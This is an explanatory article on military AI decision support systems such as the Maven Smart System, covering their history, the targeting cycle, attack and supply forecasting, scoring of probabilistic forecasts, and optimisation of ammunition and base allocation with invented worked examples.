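# Using AI predictions to allocate military resources and inform weapons-use decisions

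## What these systems do and how they came into use

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to turn data into forecasts, options or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such systems to estimate where an enemy will attack, how much ammunition a unit will need or which vehicles are about to break down. They also use the systems to plan troop and aircraft movements, and to propose targets and the weapons to use on them. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025).

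### Prediction, recommendation and decision

A prediction is an estimate of something unknown, usually with a probability or score. A recommendation is a proposed action based on predictions and an objective that someone has stated or the designers have built in. A decision is a person's commitment to act.

Suppose an artillery battalion holds 900 shells. Software uses planned fire missions and recent firing rates to estimate that the battalion will fire 1,500 over the next three days, with a 10% chance that it will fire more than 2,000. This estimate is a prediction and does not include advice about moving shells.

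To propose a delivery, the software needs more facts (depot stocks, available trucks and road conditions) and an objective. From the same forecast, it recommends sending 600 shells if the aim is to cover the expected need with as few trucks as possible, or 1,100 if the aim is to keep the risk of running out down to one in ten. The larger delivery may mean that another battalion has to wait for its trucks.

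A logistics officer then approves, changes or rejects the order. The officer may have information the software lacks, such as that the battalion is about to pull back. Examining the forecast, the recommendation and the approval separately helps to identify what went wrong, because an accurate forecast can still lead to a bad recommendation, and an officer can approve a sound recommendation without reading it.

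The US Army does much of its resupply planning by hand. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the procedure. Planners forecast the need from the pace of operations and the list of planned targets. Units report what they hold and what they expect to use over the next 72 hours, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff check the figures, find out what the supply chain can provide, write the order, and arrange transport with everyone whose area the trucks will cross. *Beyond Targeting* proposes that Maven keep a draft order constantly up to date for a commander to review and send. In July 2026 this was still a design, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco thought writing the software would be the easier part. Much of the data it would need is in individual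 units' spreadsheets and slides.

### The targeting cycle and the levels of command

Military forces decide what to strike through a repeated sequence called the targeting cycle. Commanders set objectives. Staff then develop targets by gathering evidence about what a place or object is and why striking it would serve the objective. Planners choose weapons, someone with the authority approves the strike, and forces carry it out. Analysts then assess the damage, and their findings inform the next round.

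The United States runs this sequence for aircraft on a planning schedule of roughly 72 hours, called the air tasking cycle. As Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it, guidance takes the first 12 hours and target development the next 24. Matching weapons and aircraft to targets takes 30 hours, partly overlapping with target development, and writing the detailed orders takes six. Flying then lasts 24 hours. One cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. Targets that turn up too late for the cycle go through a separate, quicker process, which can handle only a few because commanders hold back few aircraft for them.

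This cycle involves predictions at several points: what an object in an image is, what a given bomb would do to it, and whether the strike worked. Software can support any one of these judgements without changing how the others are made.

Military writers also sort decisions into three levels. At the tactical level, the units doing the fighting make decisions that concern one engagement and may take minutes. At the operational level, headquarters link many engagements into a campaign across a region, over days and weeks. At the strategic level, national leaders and the most senior commanders set the aims of a war and divide forces between regions. In CSET's examples, an air defender at the tactical level would get a list of approaching aircraft that might be a threat and the units free to intercept them, while a commander responsible for a whole region would get a note of unusual enemy behaviour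 and some ways to deter it. A wrong estimate at the tactical level can kill the people in one building, while one at a higher level can send a fleet to the wrong ocean.

### Six functions

The literature has no single accepted definition of these systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose one built on six functions, and a system has to perform all of them to qualify:

- Ingest: take in data of many kinds, such as sensor reports, imagery, weather and stock levels, and keep a connected, current store of it.
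- Generate: produce information from that store to suit each user's role, for instance a list of the units most likely to run short of ammunition.
- Enable: let users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- Automate: carry out many of the steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending orders in the right format.
- Share: give other authorised users the same picture, filtered by what each may see.
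- Interface: exchange data directly with existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

A program that only forecasts ammunition use would fail this demanding test, although it plainly supports decisions. The list also shows that these platforms do more than advise. Once a human approves a strike, Maven can send the target data and the fire order directly to the system that controls Army artillery, with no further human action before the order reaches the guns.

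### Why advice and autonomy are separate categories

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Decision support software produces an output, and a person, who carries the legal duties, decides whether to act on it. Military policy therefore sets special rules for autonomous weapons that do not apply to decision support software.

The difference depends as much on how people use a system as on what the system is. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to the Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, but only when operators switched that mode on. A former senior defence official made a similar point about Maven in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026; CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to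 connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders). The official called it "a big deal" to move from a platform that generates targets for humans to review to one that commanders use to run the targeting itself.

### Planning software before Maven

Military planners had software of this kind decades before the current wave of AI. US Transportation Command received the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) in 1991, as the US campaign against Iraqi forces in Kuwait began. It checked whether a plan for moving people and supplies was feasible and helped planners revise it quickly. Developers had built the prototype in eight weeks, and planners used it to plan the move of forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia.

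Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited a US Department of Commerce report's claim that DART alone had paid back all government investment in AI research over 30 years. A narrower version of the claim counts only money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Tate was introducing the proceedings of the research programme that DART came from and gave no calculation, so it is unclear what the figure includes.

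The same programme produced the Joint Assistant for Development and Execution (JADE), which was still a prototype in 1999. JADE helped planners draw up the long schedules of which units deploy, in what order and by what route. A planner dragged blocks of forces from old plans onto a map, and the software checked the result against the new mission's requirements and flagged what needed changing.

DART and JADE helped plan how to get forces to a war, while the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which the US Army funded from about 1996, helped plan the battle itself. A course of action is a candidate plan for which forces do what, where and when. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) explains how CADET worked. The commander supplied a sketch with about 2 to 20 high-level tasks, such as an attack along a given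 line of advance. CADET broke these into smaller tasks, assigned them to units and chose routes. It also estimated how the enemy would react and how the friendly side should respond, and worked out losses and supplies. It interleaved these calculations because each one affects the others. For example, a longer route means a later arrival, which may mean meeting an enemy who is already in place. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, CADET produced up to 500 detailed actions for the planner to review. The commander still decided the overall concept, and the developers rejected game-theory methods partly because those would have generated a strategy of their own.

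They also ran a blind test using five brigade-level scenarios from Army exercises and the plans that human staffs had written for them. They had CADET produce plans for the same scenarios, then edited some plans from each side to look like the other's work. Nine officers graded the plans without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale, CADET averaged 4.2 and the human staffs 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Each human plan had taken an estimated 16 person-hours, compared with about 0.4 for each CADET plan, including light corrections by a retired officer.

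The nine judges disagreed so much that they could easily have missed a real difference in quality. The time saving is harder to doubt, although the 16 hours is an estimate from people who knew similar exercises, and the 0.4 figure excludes the time spent entering the commander's sketch. Kott and colleagues also reported that users had trouble understanding the finished plan, even in the familiar table format that staffs use. They suspected that such a table works well for recording one's own thinking but much less well for explaining someone else's.

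Deep Green, a DARPA programme of the late 2000s, aimed to simulate many possible futures of a battle while it was under way, so that a commander could anticipate problems and prepare options before needing them.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The older planning systems ran mostly on rules and knowledge that people had entered by hand. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, began with models that learn from examples, and their initial task was much narrower. US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so the models were meant to find and label objects in the footage to show analysts where to look.

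Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against the company's part in military AI. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main contractor since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Maven is the wider programme, which includes the image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see those models' detections on a map alongside many other kinds of data.

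The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the platform was central to how the corps chose targets. An assessment quoted by CSIS credits the corps with using about 20 people in exercises to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison greatly improved Maven's reputation, although exercises are easier than war. Over the same years, the platform expanded from spotting objects to also tracking targets and recommending weapons, as DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes.

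In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract for the Maven platform. The contract at first covered five of the Pentagon's 11 combatant commands, each of which runs US operations in one region or for one function, such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was using the platform by March 2026.

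Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the latest growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Palantir has claimed that the user base doubles every six months. The figures up to January fit that rate, and the next doubling took up to eight months. None of the counts separates daily users from people who only have an account.

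Anthropic supplied Maven's language models, known as Claude, until 2026, when it refused a contract term allowing "any lawful use" and insisted on keeping its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and Anthropic went to court.

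Maven's formal status was also supposed to change. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September. Programmes of record have their own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, so they are hard to cancel. Feinberg also moved the platform's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The 2027 budget request included more than $1.5 billion to expand access. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* quoted an official who would say only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". In late November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still referred to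 a directive and did not report that the change was complete. By then the Pentagon had renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order on terminology, and its spokespersons declined to confirm who was running the Maven programme.

Even so, use of these systems has continued to spread. On 1 October 2026, a new licence opened Maven to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves, on every network that a Marine has permission to use. The previous licence covered only certain commands and only the military's secret-level network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training summit.

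Other armed forces have similar systems. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender, Ukraine has adopted Delta, and China is experimenting with both strategic and tactical decision support.

Most public attention has gone to targeting, but Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). At the conference Harper covered, Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said the department was "really good" at the tactical uses. He said it could not yet connect its supply data back to the manufacturers well enough to know today what a war of 90, 120 or 180 days would need.

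## Forecasting attacks, supply needs and readiness

Armed forces face several forecasting problems, including estimating what a long war would require, and the methods for all of them are much the same. A model finds patterns that preceded an outcome in past data, then estimates how likely that outcome is when similar patterns appear again.

Some outcomes are much easier to predict than others. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forecasts about physical systems from forecasts about human choices. A ballistic missile's impact point follows from well-understood physical laws. Weather also follows physical laws, but even with enormous amounts of data, forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Human choices follow no such laws, and analysts have to infer intentions from what people say and do, which an enemy tries to hide.

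### Equipment failures and supplies

Predictive maintenance uses sensors on an aircraft or vehicle to record signs of wear, such as vibration or heat. A model compares the readings with those that preceded past failures, and mechanics replace a part when the comparison suggests it will soon fail. The alternatives are to replace parts on a fixed schedule, which wastes good ones, or to wait until they break. The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapon systems, so even a small improvement would be worth a lot.

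The Pentagon first issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found pilot projects on some weapon systems, but no service regularly replaced parts based on forecasts. Army and Navy officials gave examples of forecasts that may have prevented accidents with the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter, but the services generally lacked the metrics to show whether such successes were typical. The services had also only begun to let units order parts before the old ones broke, so forecasts were of limited use to mechanics.

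GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 it had confirmed that the services had carried out nine. Six of the seven still open are for metrics or regular monitoring of results. The Navy has done the most and now tracks figures such as unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour. The Army said its metrics might be ready in 2027. Three of the four services audited still lack an agreed way to measure how well the forecasts work, although part failures are about the easiest thing on a battlefield to forecast because they are common and easy to verify.

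Forecasts of fuel and ammunition start from a unit's own plans. Fuel is easier to forecast because ammunition use depends much more on what the enemy does. If 40 trucks each burn 40 litres per 100 kilometres, a move of 200 kilometres takes 3,200 litres, plus an allowance for mud, detours and idling. US Northern Command, which defends North America, tried a wider range of data during the pandemic in 2020. It combined reports from troops carrying tablets with data from retailers to predict supply shortages and possible virus hotspots, so that it could place supplies in advance. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) describes this test but does not report how many of the predicted shortages occurred.

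### The later readiness of units deployed now

Keeping a squadron abroad for another three months lowers its readiness later, because aircraft become overdue for overhaul and crews miss training. The Readiness Decision Impact Model is meant to estimate that effect before leaders decide. It began in the Marine Corps, and by 2021 the Pentagon was developing it to project how senior leaders' decisions would affect individual units years ahead, as Defense One's *Data and DOD's pivot from 'fight tonight'* (2021) reported.

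A user can ask the model, for example, how extending a squadron's deployment now would affect its maintenance in two years. The model pulls data from several databases and produces an estimate in minutes. Gathering the same information by hand can take weeks, according to Military Times' *New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness* (2022), and staff could generally predict the effects only within the current budget year. The model was still in development in December 2022, and officials hoped to have the aviation maintenance part ready the following spring. They left training for later because its quality varies so much that it is hard to quantify. Kimberly Jackson, the Pentagon official responsible for force readiness, said the model "might not change a decision" but would show leaders the trade-offs and how they could reduce them.

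Military Times gave no accuracy figures, and good ones would be hard to get. A two-year forecast takes two years to check, and leaders may change the deployment, budget or maintenance plan in the meantime. Input quality is another problem. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, found in *Risk Management of Strategic Readiness* that the department has plenty of readiness data but struggles to turn it into timely assessments, partly because the data's quality is uncertain.

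### Warnings of attack

Raven Sentry was a US system meant to forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College described it in the journal *Parameters* in 2024. Intelligence officers began developing it in 2019, when US forces were shrinking and fewer analysts were available to watch for attacks. The model used unclassified information, including records of past attacks, weather, calendar events, and news and social media reports. It searched for combinations that had preceded attacks on district and provincial centres, and analysts could then examine the places it flagged with other sensors. By October 2020 it was about 70% accurate. Spahr judged this comparable to the accuracy of human analysts and said the system was much faster. The project ended with the US withdrawal in August 2021, which left little time to test whether that performance would last.

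Northern Command tested warnings on a larger scale in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which it began in December 2020. The first was a digital table-top exercise with AI alerts about movements by major military powers. The third, in July 2021, involved all 11 combatant commands and added a supply problem in which an opponent threatened a route such as the Panama Canal. General Glen VanHerck, who led Northern Command, explained the alerts to Defense One with the example of a car park. Software learns how many cars are normally there and sends an alert when the number changes by more than a set amount. Staff can then point a satellite at the car park.

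VanHerck said that this gave "days of advanced warning". The extra time comes from detecting changes within minutes, in images that analysts might previously never have opened. This is a real gain, but a car park can be unusually full for many harmless reasons, so detecting one is not yet forecasting an attack. The official account, NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*, covers the aims and participants but does not give the number of alerts or how many were right.

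Later experiments have concentrated on moving data. The Pentagon's AI office took over the series in 2022 and has since run an experiment roughly every 90 days. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025), citing an internal document, reported that the thirteenth, in spring 2025, sent data across poor connections and linked several generative AI tools to existing military workflows. None of the listed successes concerned forecast accuracy. The experiments serve CJADC2, the plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring the plan's progress and that awareness of the experiments' lessons was limited.

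### Why most warnings of rare events are false

An accuracy of 70% can mean that 70% of attacks had a warning beforehand, or that 70% of warnings came before an attack. When attacks are rare, these two figures can differ greatly.

In an invented example, an analyst follows 100 districts for ten weeks, or 1,000 district-weeks, and attacks occur in 20 of those district-weeks. The model gives a warning before 70% of the attacks and a false alarm in 10% of the district-weeks without an attack.

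| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| No warning | 6 | 882 | 888 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 112 warnings are right, or one in eight. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common attacks are among all the cases: here, 2%. The quiet weeks outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so even a modest rate of false alarms among them swamps the correct warnings. In probabilities:

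P(attack | warning) = (0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.125

Suppose the same model is used in a more violent province, where attacks occur in 200 of 1,000 district-weeks. It now gives 140 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so 64% are right, although the model has not improved. For even half its warnings to be right in the quieter province, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.4%.

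### Scoring a forecast

The example also shows why accuracy, the share of all cases a model gets right, is a poor measure. The model is right in 896 of the 1,000 cases, but a model that never gave a warning would be right in 980.

Forecasters therefore prefer to score probabilities. The Brier score takes the stated probability *p* for each case, subtracts the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), squares the difference and averages over all cases:

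Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here are four ways of forecasting the same 1,000 district-weeks:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every warning means 100%, no warning means 0% | 0.1040 |
| Always 0% | 0.0200 |
| Always 2% | 0.0196 |
| Warning means 12.5%, no warning means 0.7% | 0.0182 |

The first and last rows use the same model and the same warnings. Treating each warning as a certainty scores five times worse than predicting peace everywhere. With calibrated probabilities, the model beats every other forecast in the table, but its lead over a constant forecast of 2% is only about 7%, because most cases are quiet weeks on which any sensible forecast scores well.

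The last row does better because its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. As *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) explains, if a model gives a 30% chance of at least 100 deaths in each of ten cases, three of the ten should turn out that way. A constant 2% is perfectly calibrated in the invented example, but it doesn't help a commander choose between districts. Good forecasts also need to be sharp, which means giving narrow ranges or probabilities that differ clearly between cases.

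For quantities such as the number of deaths, Hegre and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to every possible value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the number will be x or lower, y is the number observed, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A forecast scores well if it puts most of its probability close to y. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error.

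### What public conflict forecasts achieve

Military warning systems rarely publish enough for outsiders to measure their accuracy, but the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) does. Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run it, and every month they forecast deaths in armed conflicts up to three years ahead. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, but the researchers rarely learn how because of political sensitivities. In 2024, Canada's defence department and armed forces launched a public contest to forecast conflict deaths, with VIEWS as technical partner.

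ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* reported that VIEWS's country-level forecasts correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Wars tend to continue, so copying the previous year's list might have worked nearly as well, but ReliefWeb did not make that comparison.

The contests that the VIEWS team organises include such baselines. In an earlier contest on changes in the number of deaths, most models scored worse than a forecast of no change, according to Hegre and colleagues. Even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places. The models have few examples to learn from, because 87% of country-months have no deaths. When the researchers divide the map into squares about 55 kilometres across, that share rises to 99%.

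A single-number forecast can also hide the most important risk. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and a government would want to prepare for these very differently. National totals have the same problem. In late 2025, the central VIEWS estimate for Ukraine in 2026 was 28,300 deaths, less than half of the 59,600 already recorded for 2025. The estimate is an average that allows for the possibility of the war ending, so it can be well below the toll if the fighting continues. For this reason, Hegre and colleagues now ask contestants for a full spread of probabilities.

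Forecasts tend to blur on finer maps. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) compared forecasts for the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, but only seven squares reached that level. Its forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. Only 0.2% of the study's observations were above zero, so a model has too few examples to learn which square will become violent next and spreads moderate numbers around recently violent places.

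Schincariol tried another method, called ShapeFinder. It searches history for episodes in which violence spread in a similar shape over space and time, then forecasts from what followed them. ShapeFinder predicted eight such squares on the same border and also beat VIEWS in the wider test across Africa and the Middle East. Users can look up the past cases behind each forecast to help them judge whether the comparison makes sense. However, the method uses only records of past deaths, so it has no data to forecast from in a place that has been peaceful.

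Timing is even harder to predict. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) found that its models, like earlier ones, predicted the location of deaths better than the month. For a military planner, such forecasts are therefore more useful for decisions such as where to keep a reserve than for decisions such as which night to put everyone on alert.

### When conditions change or the enemy adapts

All these scores describe past performance, and they apply to the future only if it resembles the data. The two often differ, which is called distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues give the example of 2020, when models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail as the pandemic changed people's habits. They also show overhead images of Houston, Germany and Russia, which look so different that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston might do poorly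 in the other two.

In war, the enemy is also trying to cause the shift. In comments on its own *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that an enemy may behave in deliberately deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete. An enemy who learns that analysts are watching VanHerck's car park can have the drivers park somewhere else, or fill it every few weeks until the analysts stop paying attention.

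Suppose that the insurgents in the invented example change their habits and the model now catches 35% of attacks instead of 70%. Seven of its 105 warnings are now right, or one in 15. The staff may take a while to notice, because they would see only about four attacks in two weeks, and getting warnings before one or two of them instead of three could easily be bad luck. Retraining the model takes longer, because it needs data from enough attacks that follow the new pattern.

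Simulated data can fill gaps where people understand the mechanics and can test the simulation, as with missiles or ships. It helps much less with social and political behaviour. Probasco and colleagues add that real data is uneven even about a force's own units, because some units have poor communications, while a single busy sensor elsewhere can flood the system with data and draw attention to its area.

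Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Probasco and colleagues compare it to flipping a coin, where more flips confirm more precisely that heads comes up half the time but don't help predict the next flip. They also mention rock, paper, scissors, which is closer to war because a player who expects you to predict their next move has a reason to choose a different one.

### Acting on a forecast changes the record

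Even if the enemy doesn't know about the forecasts, acting on them changes the data. In the earlier example of 112 warnings, if commanders sent troops to every one of those places, their presence might deter half of the 14 attacks that would otherwise have happened there. The record would then show seven attacks after 112 warnings, or one in 16, instead of one in eight. It would also show 13 attacks in total, seven of them with a warning, so the model would appear to catch 54% of attacks instead of 70%. If engineers then retrained the model on this record, it would underestimate the danger when the same warning signs appeared again.

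Troops can also increase the amount of violence on record. A patrol finds bombs and hears shots that nobody would otherwise have reported, and it gives insurgents a target. The district then appears more violent, the model produces more warnings for it, and more patrols go there. A district without patrols may look peaceful because nobody is there to report violence. An analyst could not easily tell from the numbers alone whether the model had identified a dangerous district or helped to make it dangerous.

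Maintenance has a milder form of the same problem, because a mechanic who replaces a part early never sees whether it would have failed. A fairly simple solution is to inspect the old part for wear.

When troops respond to a warning and no attack follows, staff cannot tell whether the response prevented an attack or the warning was false. They can record what they did after each warning, and keep the cases where troops responded separate when they score or retrain the model. Leaving some warnings unanswered at random would give a cleaner test, but few commanders would accept the risk. Commanders never have enough troops to answer every warning, so some unanswered warnings will be available for comparison anyway. That comparison is somewhat biased, because commanders will have answered the warnings that worried them most.

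### What forecasts can still do well

A forecast can be useful even when most of its warnings are false. In the original example, a force with enough drones to watch 112 of the 1,000 district-weeks would be watching during about two attacks if it chose at random and 14 if it followed the warnings. The seven out of eight warnings that turn out to be false would waste some flying hours. The same warnings would be a bad reason to evacuate a town or strike someone, because a mistake would do much more harm. Analysts used Raven Sentry's warnings to decide where to look, a use in which a false warning does less harm.

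Forecasts also do well when physical wear, distance or known plans largely determine the outcome and someone measures the results. Examples include the fuel needed for a road move and the remaining life of a gearbox. Probasco and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for any prediction that is not based on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. They note that few tactical or operational models without that basis have ever been adequately validated.

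The wording of a forecast can also help officers evaluate it. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display giving a 90% chance of an uprising with one showing that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same three indicators. Both may use the same arithmetic, but the second lets an officer ask how many past cases there were and whether this one is really like them.

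## Turning forecasts into orders for troops, supplies and aircraft

A logistics officer cannot work out how many trucks to send to a unit from a 10% chance of attack alone. Planners first have to set up an allocation problem. They list the quantities they can choose, called decision variables, such as the number of truckloads for each unit. They add constraints, which are limits such as the stock in the depot, the trucks and crews available, and the hours left before the order must go out. They also need an objective, a formula that scores every possible plan. The software then searches the plans that stay within the limits for the one with the best score.

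Staff can check most constraints by counting, but someone has to choose the objective. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) describes earlier research on dividing fire between enemy units, where the objective is a weighted total of surviving friendly forces minus a weighted total of surviving enemy forces. Whoever sets the weights decides how many friendly losses to accept for a given number of enemy losses.

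### Ten truckloads for two units

In an invented example, a depot has ten truckloads of ammunition for two units. Unit B needs six. Unit A needs four on a quiet day or ten if the enemy attacks it, which happens with probability *p*. The staff assign a penalty of 1 point for each missing load at B and 10 points for each missing load at A during an attack.

If A gets four loads and B gets six, both have enough on a quiet day, but A is six short in an attack. Moving one load from B to A saves 10 points if the attack comes, or 10*p* on average, and loses 1 point at B either way, so the move is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1. The same calculation applies to each of B's six loads, so the best plan gives B all six if *p* is below 0.1 and none if it is above.

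If *x* is the number of loads sent to A, from four to ten, then:

Average cost = 10*p*(10 − *x*) + (*x* − 4)

Planning software solves the same problem for many units and many possible situations:

Minimise Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ cᵢₛ × max(0, dᵢₛ − xᵢ), subject to Σᵢ xᵢ ≤ total loads

Here pₛ is the probability of situation *s*, and xᵢ is the number of loads sent to unit *i*. The unit needs dᵢₛ loads in that situation, and cᵢₛ is the penalty for each missing load. Other constraints can be added as extra lines. For example, if only seven trucks can reach A in time, A can get at most seven loads, whatever the forecast.

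A small forecast error can therefore reverse a plan. B gets six loads if the forecast is 9% and none if it is 11%, and few attack forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish the two. Such a small error adds little to the average penalty, though. If the true chance is 11% and the staff plan for 9%, the average penalty is 6.6 points instead of 6. Larger errors are much worse. Planning for 5% when the true chance is 20% doubles the average penalty from 6 to 12. These averages don't show the effect on the soldiers in B, who get either everything they need or nothing.

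The plan flips at 10% only because the staff said that a missing load matters ten times as much at A. At a ratio of five it would flip at 20%, and at a ratio of 20 it would flip at 5%. In the earlier forecasting example, a warning meant a 12.5% chance of attack, which would send every load to A at a ratio of ten but change nothing at a ratio of five. The right ratio can't be worked out from past attacks, because it depends on how much the commander values the people and the ground at each place. If a programmer set ten as the default, the programmer made that judgement, and an officer who sees only the finished plan may not know that anyone made it.

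The all-or-nothing result also depends on the simplifying assumption that every missing load at B does the same harm. In practice, the first missing load might use up a reserve, and the sixth might leave the guns unable to fire. Suppose the first does 1 point of harm, the second 2, and so on up to 6. At a 35% chance of attack, the best plan moves three loads, and it moves all six only above 60%. The plan now changes gradually with the forecast, but someone has to judge six levels of harm instead of one.

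### Planning for the likeliest, the average and the worst case

The same ten loads show how much depends on which future the staff plan for.

| Loads to A / B | Cost if quiet | Cost if attacked | Average cost at *p* = 5% | Average cost at *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 6 | 0 | 60 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 / 5 | 1 | 51 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 10 / 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At a 20% chance of attack, a staff that plans for the most likely outcome, no attack, chooses the first row. That choice works perfectly on four days in five and very badly on the rest. A staff that plans for the worst case chooses the last row however unlikely an attack is. At a 1% chance of attack, the last row would cost ten times as much on average as the first.

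"Planning for the average" can mean planning for the average need or choosing the plan with the lowest average cost. At a 20% chance of attack, A's average need is 5.2 loads. A staff that rounds this to five gets the middle row, which is poor because A will need either four loads or ten. A spreadsheet that replaces each uncertain need with its average gives the same result without anyone noticing. Choosing the plan with the lowest average cost is much better, and at 20% this means sending all ten loads to A.

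Planners can also start with a plan for the most likely case and make it more cautious. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026) works through a civilian example, placing relief supplies before a storm. The model takes the storm's most likely path as its baseline and adds a penalty for storing supplies on that path. The user sets the penalty separately for each type of supply. A high penalty for water moves water stocks away from the path, where they are safer but take longer to deliver. Users can also lower the estimated risk at a particular site, for example if its supplies are in an underground bunker.

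Postponing part of the decision is often better still. If the six disputed truckloads can wait at a crossroads within reach of both units until the enemy's intentions are clear, the penalty is 0 points on a quiet day and 6 in an attack. At a 20% chance of attack, that averages 1.2 points, compared with 6 for the best plan fixed in advance. However, the trucks sit idle while they wait, and the road to A has to stay open during the attack.

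Researchers call this a two-stage problem, because some resources go out before the situation is clear and others respond afterwards. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee et al., 2026) cites a study that applied the method to stationing US Army helicopters. It also cites research on medical evacuation, where the nearest available aircraft may be the only one that could reach the next casualty. In realistic scenarios, a method that planned ahead did 31% better than always sending the nearest one.

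### When the enemy can see the plan

Unlike a storm, an enemy can change its plans after learning where supplies are kept. Norris and colleagues simulated this problem by placing aircraft, fuel, munitions and maintenance crews at real bases in the Pacific and Europe, with invented values and threats. They compared several planning methods on 50 hostile scenarios that had not been used to develop the methods. The scores measure how much readiness remained in the worst case, so higher is better.

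| Planning method | Pacific | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the most valuable base first and ignore threats | 0.272 | 0.290 |
| Plan for the average threat | 0.324 | 0.327 |
| Plan for the worst threat at each base | 0.338 | 0.337 |
| Plan for an enemy that reacts | 0.320 | 0.312 |

Every method that considered threats did better than the one that ignored them. Norris and colleagues write that current practice mostly resembles the method that ignored threats, but few human staffs would ignore enemy missiles altogether, so that method is easy to beat. Worst-case planning scored highest, but its margins of error overlap with those of average-case planning. The most elaborate method did slightly worse than average-case planning.

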